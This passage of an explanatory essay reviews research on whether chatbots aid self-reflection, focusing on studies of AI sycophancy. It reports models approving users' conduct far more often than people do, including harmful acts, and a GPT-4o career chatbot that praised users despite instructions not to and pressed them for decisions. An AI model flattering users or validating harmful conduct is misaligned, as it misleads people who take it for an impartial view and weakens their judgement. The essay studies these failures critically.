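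The figures end four years before ChatGPT appeared, so they can't show whether chatbots affect empathy. If a future survey finds that empathy has fallen again, chatbots will be only one possible cause, along with the pandemic, politics and changes in who goes to college. Researchers could begin to separate these causes only if they had measured empathy in chatbot users and similar non-users from the start. Few teenagers who have never used a chatbot are left to recruit for such a study.

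## Whether chatbots help or hinder self-reflection

The woman who shouted at her sister could understand how her sister felt at dinner without ever reflecting on why she lost her temper or whether she owes an apology. She can discuss all of this with a chatbot that night, before talking to anyone who was there, so the chatbot's replies may shape how she sees the evening.

### Venting, rumination and reflection

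People can talk about themselves for hours without reflecting. Venting is expressing a feeling to get some relief, as the woman does when she types that her sister always does this and she is sick of it. Rumination is going over the same painful thoughts without making progress. She is ruminating if she is replaying the joke at two in the morning and asking why this always happens to her. She reflects when she tries to find out something about herself that she didn't know or had avoided, for example, that she had half wanted a fight.

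A chatbot can encourage venting, rumination or reflection. If it agrees with every complaint, it rewards venting. It can also let someone ruminate for longer than a friend would put up with, and even a sensible question ("Why do you think she said it?") may start them ruminating again. A rough sign of reflection is that the person ends the conversation with a thought they didn't start with, especially an unwelcome one. Researchers have mostly measured two narrower things, whether people think they were right and whether they intend to make amends.

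### How often chatbots side with the user

The main evidence that chatbots hinder self-reflection comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 language models three sets of messages and measured how often the models approved of what the user had done or planned to do:

- **3,027 requests for personal advice.** The models approved in 87% of cases on average. People who had answered the same requests, mostly on Reddit, approved in 39%.
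- **2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole** whose writers had lost a readers' vote on who was at fault in a quarrel. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them.
- **6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions**, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models approved in 47% of cases.

The models approved more than twice as often as humans did (87% versus 39%). The abstract's figure of "49% more often than humans" is the gap in percentage points.

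For the advice requests and the harmful actions, the percentages cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The researchers left out neutral replies and those that approved only by implication, because human checkers could not reliably tell the two apart. For the advice requests, this removed 57% to 86% of replies, depending on the model, according to counts in a preprint of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Across all replies to these requests, the models openly approved in about 25%, rather than nearly 90%, which is still about twice the rate for people (about 12%).

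Approval can also be hard to recognise. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model's reply called this "unconventional" and suggested that it came from a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The reply did not say outright that the deception was right, so someone who wanted an impartial opinion could easily mistake it for one.

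### One dilemma and two replies

The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In one of their dilemmas, adapted from a Reddit post, the writer's wife is six weeks pregnant. The writer quietly told their parents the news at a Christmas gathering in the house of a brother whose wife had miscarried three weeks earlier. When the other siblings became suspicious, the writer told them too and asked them to keep it quiet. The brother told his wife, who cried for the rest of Christmas. The writer asks, "Am I in the wrong?"

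GPT-4o wrote both replies to the post. The sycophantic one says that sharing joyful news is natural, that the writer tried to be considerate and that they should not feel guilty. The other, written to match the Reddit verdict, says that the news could have waited and points out that the writer announced a pregnancy in the home of a woman who had just lost one. It adds that such insensitivity may be why she isn't close to the writer's family, although the post seems to mean that she isn't close to her own.

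The flattering reply mentions the miscarriage mainly to credit the writer with being careful about it. The critical reply gives the writer something to think about, but it also passes judgment and gets a detail wrong. Neither asks a question. A third reply might have asked how the brother was supposed to keep the news from his wife, and let the writer work out the rest.

### Three experiments

In two of the experiments, participants imagined that they had written such a post and read one of the replies. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. Throughout the conversation, the chatbot either took their side or maintained that they had been wrong. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation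 or change something about themselves.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, flattering compared with critical | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dilemma, labelled as written by an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

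The percentages compare average ratings, so they don't mean that 62% of people changed their minds. In the live chat, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated their own rightness at about 5.2 versus 4.2, and their willingness to make amends at about 4.4 versus 4.9.

A warm tone made no significant difference to either rating. This is consistent with the finding that training a model to be warm makes it more sycophantic, because in this study the researchers changed the tone but kept the verdict the same. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much.

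Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and, in the live chat, said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. In written comments, 7% of those who had received flattering replies called the AI objective or unbiased without being asked, about the same as the 8% among the others. In the experiment that varied the label, flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. People can allow for a friend's kindness when they recognize it, but these participants apparently didn't notice that the chatbot was flattering them.

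In the live chats, the flattering chatbot also brought up the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the critical one did. This difference may explain part of the effect, although the analysis was exploratory.

### Flattery or the lack of challenge

The researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the experiments compare flattery with disagreement. Because participants gave their ratings only afterwards, the results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. People may have come to the live chat rating their rightness at 4.7, in which case flattery raised the rating by half a point and criticism lowered it by half a point. The results would be the same if they had started at 5.2, with flattery having no effect and criticism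 lowering the rating by a full point.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral chatbot, and found no effect of flattery on intellectual humility over three weeks or on perspective-taking after one conversation. Those outcomes differ from believing one is right, but the null results make it more likely that disagreement produced part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found.

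When the researchers gave the live conversations to the standard versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, both approved of the user's conduct at rates close to those of the flattering chatbot. People who took a quarrel to ChatGPT in 2025 therefore probably missed a challenge that a differently designed chatbot could have given them. This supports the view that a chatbot's effect on self-reflection depends on its design. Critics such as Turkle also need to show that users reflect less than they would have without a chatbot, which the study couldn't test because it had no comparison group who talked to nobody.

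It is also unclear whether the critical chatbot improved anyone's judgement. The researchers looked for real conflicts in which either side might have a point, and the critical chatbot blamed the user every time. Some of these users had presumably behaved well and left the chat doubting that they had.

### From intentions to apologies

Minutes after the conversation, participants reported what they were willing to do, but nobody checked whether they later apologized. The closest measure of behavior comes from the imagined dilemmas, where participants wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. However, the instructions were to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so many may have repeated the verdict they had just read. They also risked nothing, since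 nobody would receive the message.

The effect on making amends was about a third as large for real conflicts as for the first imagined dilemma. People know more about their own quarrels than they can learn about an imagined one from a short post, and they have usually formed an opinion already. The effect might shrink further if the other person texts to say they are hurt, or grow if someone returns to the chatbot every night.

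### Whether Reddit is a fair standard

The Reddit verdicts are a rough guide to who was wrong, because voters have only the writer's account and the researchers took the top comment as the verdict. In *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that highly rated comments and expert answers may not reflect how people respond to each other in everyday life, where they also flatter. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathic and be less pleasant to use (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

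Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on what people want from a chatbot. Many people treat it as a neutral outside opinion, so the researchers compared it with strangers who had no stake in the quarrel. Judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. The researchers accept that nobody knows whether people closer to the user would side with the user more often or less often.

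This is a good answer for users who think they are getting an impartial view. It doesn't settle whether chatbots make people less reflective than they would otherwise be, because many users would turn to a loyal friend instead. If the woman's best friend would also have told her that she was right to walk out, using the chatbot that evening didn't make her any less reflective.

In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked advice from language models above top-voted Reddit advice overall, as well as for effectiveness and warmth. This doesn't refute Cheng and colleagues, because good advice can still be too lenient about blame, but it is a reason not to treat every departure from the Reddit verdict as a mistake.

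### Whether newer models flatter less

Based on the preprint's counts, when users described harmful actions, GPT-5 openly approved in about 4% of all its replies, compared with about 15% for the older GPT-4o. For ordinary requests for advice, GPT-5 openly approved more often, in 39% of its replies compared with 19% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 seems more careful than GPT-4o about harm but no less agreeable about everyday matters.

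Differences between companies were at least as large. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash took a clear side on a harmful action, it approved 25% of the time, compared with 29% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 71% for DeepSeek-V3. Developers can evidently reduce this kind of approval. Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current chatbots.

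A newer model isn't automatically a better adviser. The experts in *When AI Gives Advice* scored GPT-4o above GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

### Overconfidence and following advice

Flattery may also affect opinions unrelated to a quarrel. In a 2025 paper cited in *Pander Score* (2026), Steve Rathje, Meryl Ye and colleagues found that sycophantic AI makes people's attitudes more extreme and leaves them overconfident. A more extreme attitude can still be correct, but overconfidence hinders self-reflection more directly, because people who are certain have little reason to re-examine their conduct.

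Chatbots' tendency to agree with users matters more because many people say they follow chatbots' advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied 2,302 British adults. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed its advice. Among people who rated their problem as very severe, the figure was 62%.

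But 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed the chatbot's advice too. Many people may have followed easy suggestions or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, so the 16-point difference is better evidence of the chatbot's influence than the 75.6%. An exploratory analysis linked flattery to following advice more often. Flattery may persuade people, or people who were already keen to act may have drawn more praise from the chatbot.

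*Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants seldom adopted an AI's moral advice if it was badly justified. They evidently weighed the reasons, at least when the reasons were poor enough. A flattering reply can be harder to resist because it gives plausible reasons for a conclusion the user already likes.

The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had chatted about hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups did not differ. Feeling worse at first is not necessarily a bad sign, since thinking honestly about a problem such as a failing marriage is unpleasant. Useful reflection might be expected to bring some benefit later, but twenty minutes may have been too short for that. Because both groups talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show how they would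 have felt without it. Luettgau and colleagues also measured well-being, not self-knowledge, and a person can learn an unwelcome truth without feeling better for it.

### Chatbots that ask questions

Some researchers have built chatbots to prompt reflection. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) describes several, including MindfulDiary, which helped psychiatric patients keep a daily journal through conversation, and ExploreSelf, which asks questions adapted to the user's problem. Users tend to say that such conversations deepen their reflection, but most of the studies were short and small and had no comparison group, so they can't show whether writing on a blank page would have worked as well. In one study, people who wrote with a program called DiaryMate adopted the language model's description of their emotions in place of their own. If someone writes that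 an event annoyed her and the chatbot suggests that she felt humiliated, she may later remember the event as humiliating.

In a randomised trial by Soh and colleagues, young adults spent four days thinking about their careers, either in conversation with GPT-4o or by answering nearly identical questions on a form. The researchers ran the trial first with 165 students and then with a national sample, of whom 224 finished. Daily surveys suggested that both formats helped.

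By the end of the larger study, the people who had talked to the chatbot were less committed to their career plans, and more doubtful about them, than the people who had used the form. They also reported a weaker sense of purpose. But they were more flexible, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of careers. All the differences were small (β between 0.04 and 0.13).

The chatbot's users had more doubt about their career plans and also scored lower on exploring them in depth. Honest reflection can raise doubt, since it may show that a plan is a poor one, but it should also have increased in-depth exploration. The form costs almost nothing to run, so this evidence gives little reason to prefer the chatbot for helping people settle on a plan.

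Nepal and colleagues then went through all 17,930 conversation turns to find out why. The designers had told the chatbot not to flatter, but it praised participants in half of its turns. They had also told it to challenge people gently, but it almost never did. It did follow instructions that are easy to check, such as a limit on reply length.

The praise was not linked to any outcome, but the people the chatbot pressed most to decide ended up the most doubtful. The form included one request for each decision, whereas the chatbot repeated its request if the person hesitated. Nepal and colleagues consider this pressure the most likely explanation for the trial's result. But people who were doubtful to begin with would have hesitated more and so received more pressure. Researchers would have to vary the number of requests at random to tell whether the pressure caused the doubt.

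### A friendly chat or a journal

*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment comparing journaling with conversation that had no particular purpose. 52 students in Singapore talked to ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes on five evenings, and wrote a journal for at least five minutes on five others. About half started with the chats and the rest with the journal.

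Self-esteem averaged 2.63 on a four-point scale after the week of chats and 2.72 after the week of journaling. Ho and colleagues write that chatting lowered self-esteem and journaling raised it. But they did not measure it beforehand, so journaling might have raised it while the chats had no effect, or the chats might have lowered it.

The difference may also be due to chance. Of ten exploratory outcomes, including loneliness, anxiety and mood, only self-esteem differed significantly, and its *p*-value of 0.045 was just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

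Ho and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may prompt less reflection than a journal. This is plausible because a chatbot's reply usually supplies the next topic, while a person writing in a journal has to choose it. But Ho and colleagues did not measure reflection, and a student can ruminate in a journal as easily as in a chat.

### Which questions help

A chatbot's style of conversation seems to matter more than its mere presence. Sharma, Vohra and Vowels (2026), in *Conversational AI and Personal Growth*, reviewed 130 studies of chatbots used for therapy, companionship and education. They conclude that Socratic questions, which lead people to examine their own reasoning, can help them see a situation differently, and that reflective dialogue can help them explore who they are. A directive style mostly passes on information, and unconditional validation hinders growth. The review did not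 formally assess the quality of the studies, so it summarizes what researchers have reported more than it tests their findings.

The career trial suggests that the kind of question matters too. If a chatbot asks the woman three times, "Are you going to apologize?", it is pressing her for a decision, and she may give in or become more stubborn without learning anything. She could answer "What had the evening been like for you before the joke?" by describing what she can observe, and her envy might come up in the answer.

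Telling a chatbot to challenge people and avoid flattery doesn't ensure that it will. GPT-4o was given both instructions and mostly failed to follow them, which researchers discovered only by reading the conversations. Nepal and colleagues therefore recommend instructions that someone can check against the transcripts, such as a limit on how often the chatbot may ask for a decision. They also want the chatbot to accept it when a person declines to decide.
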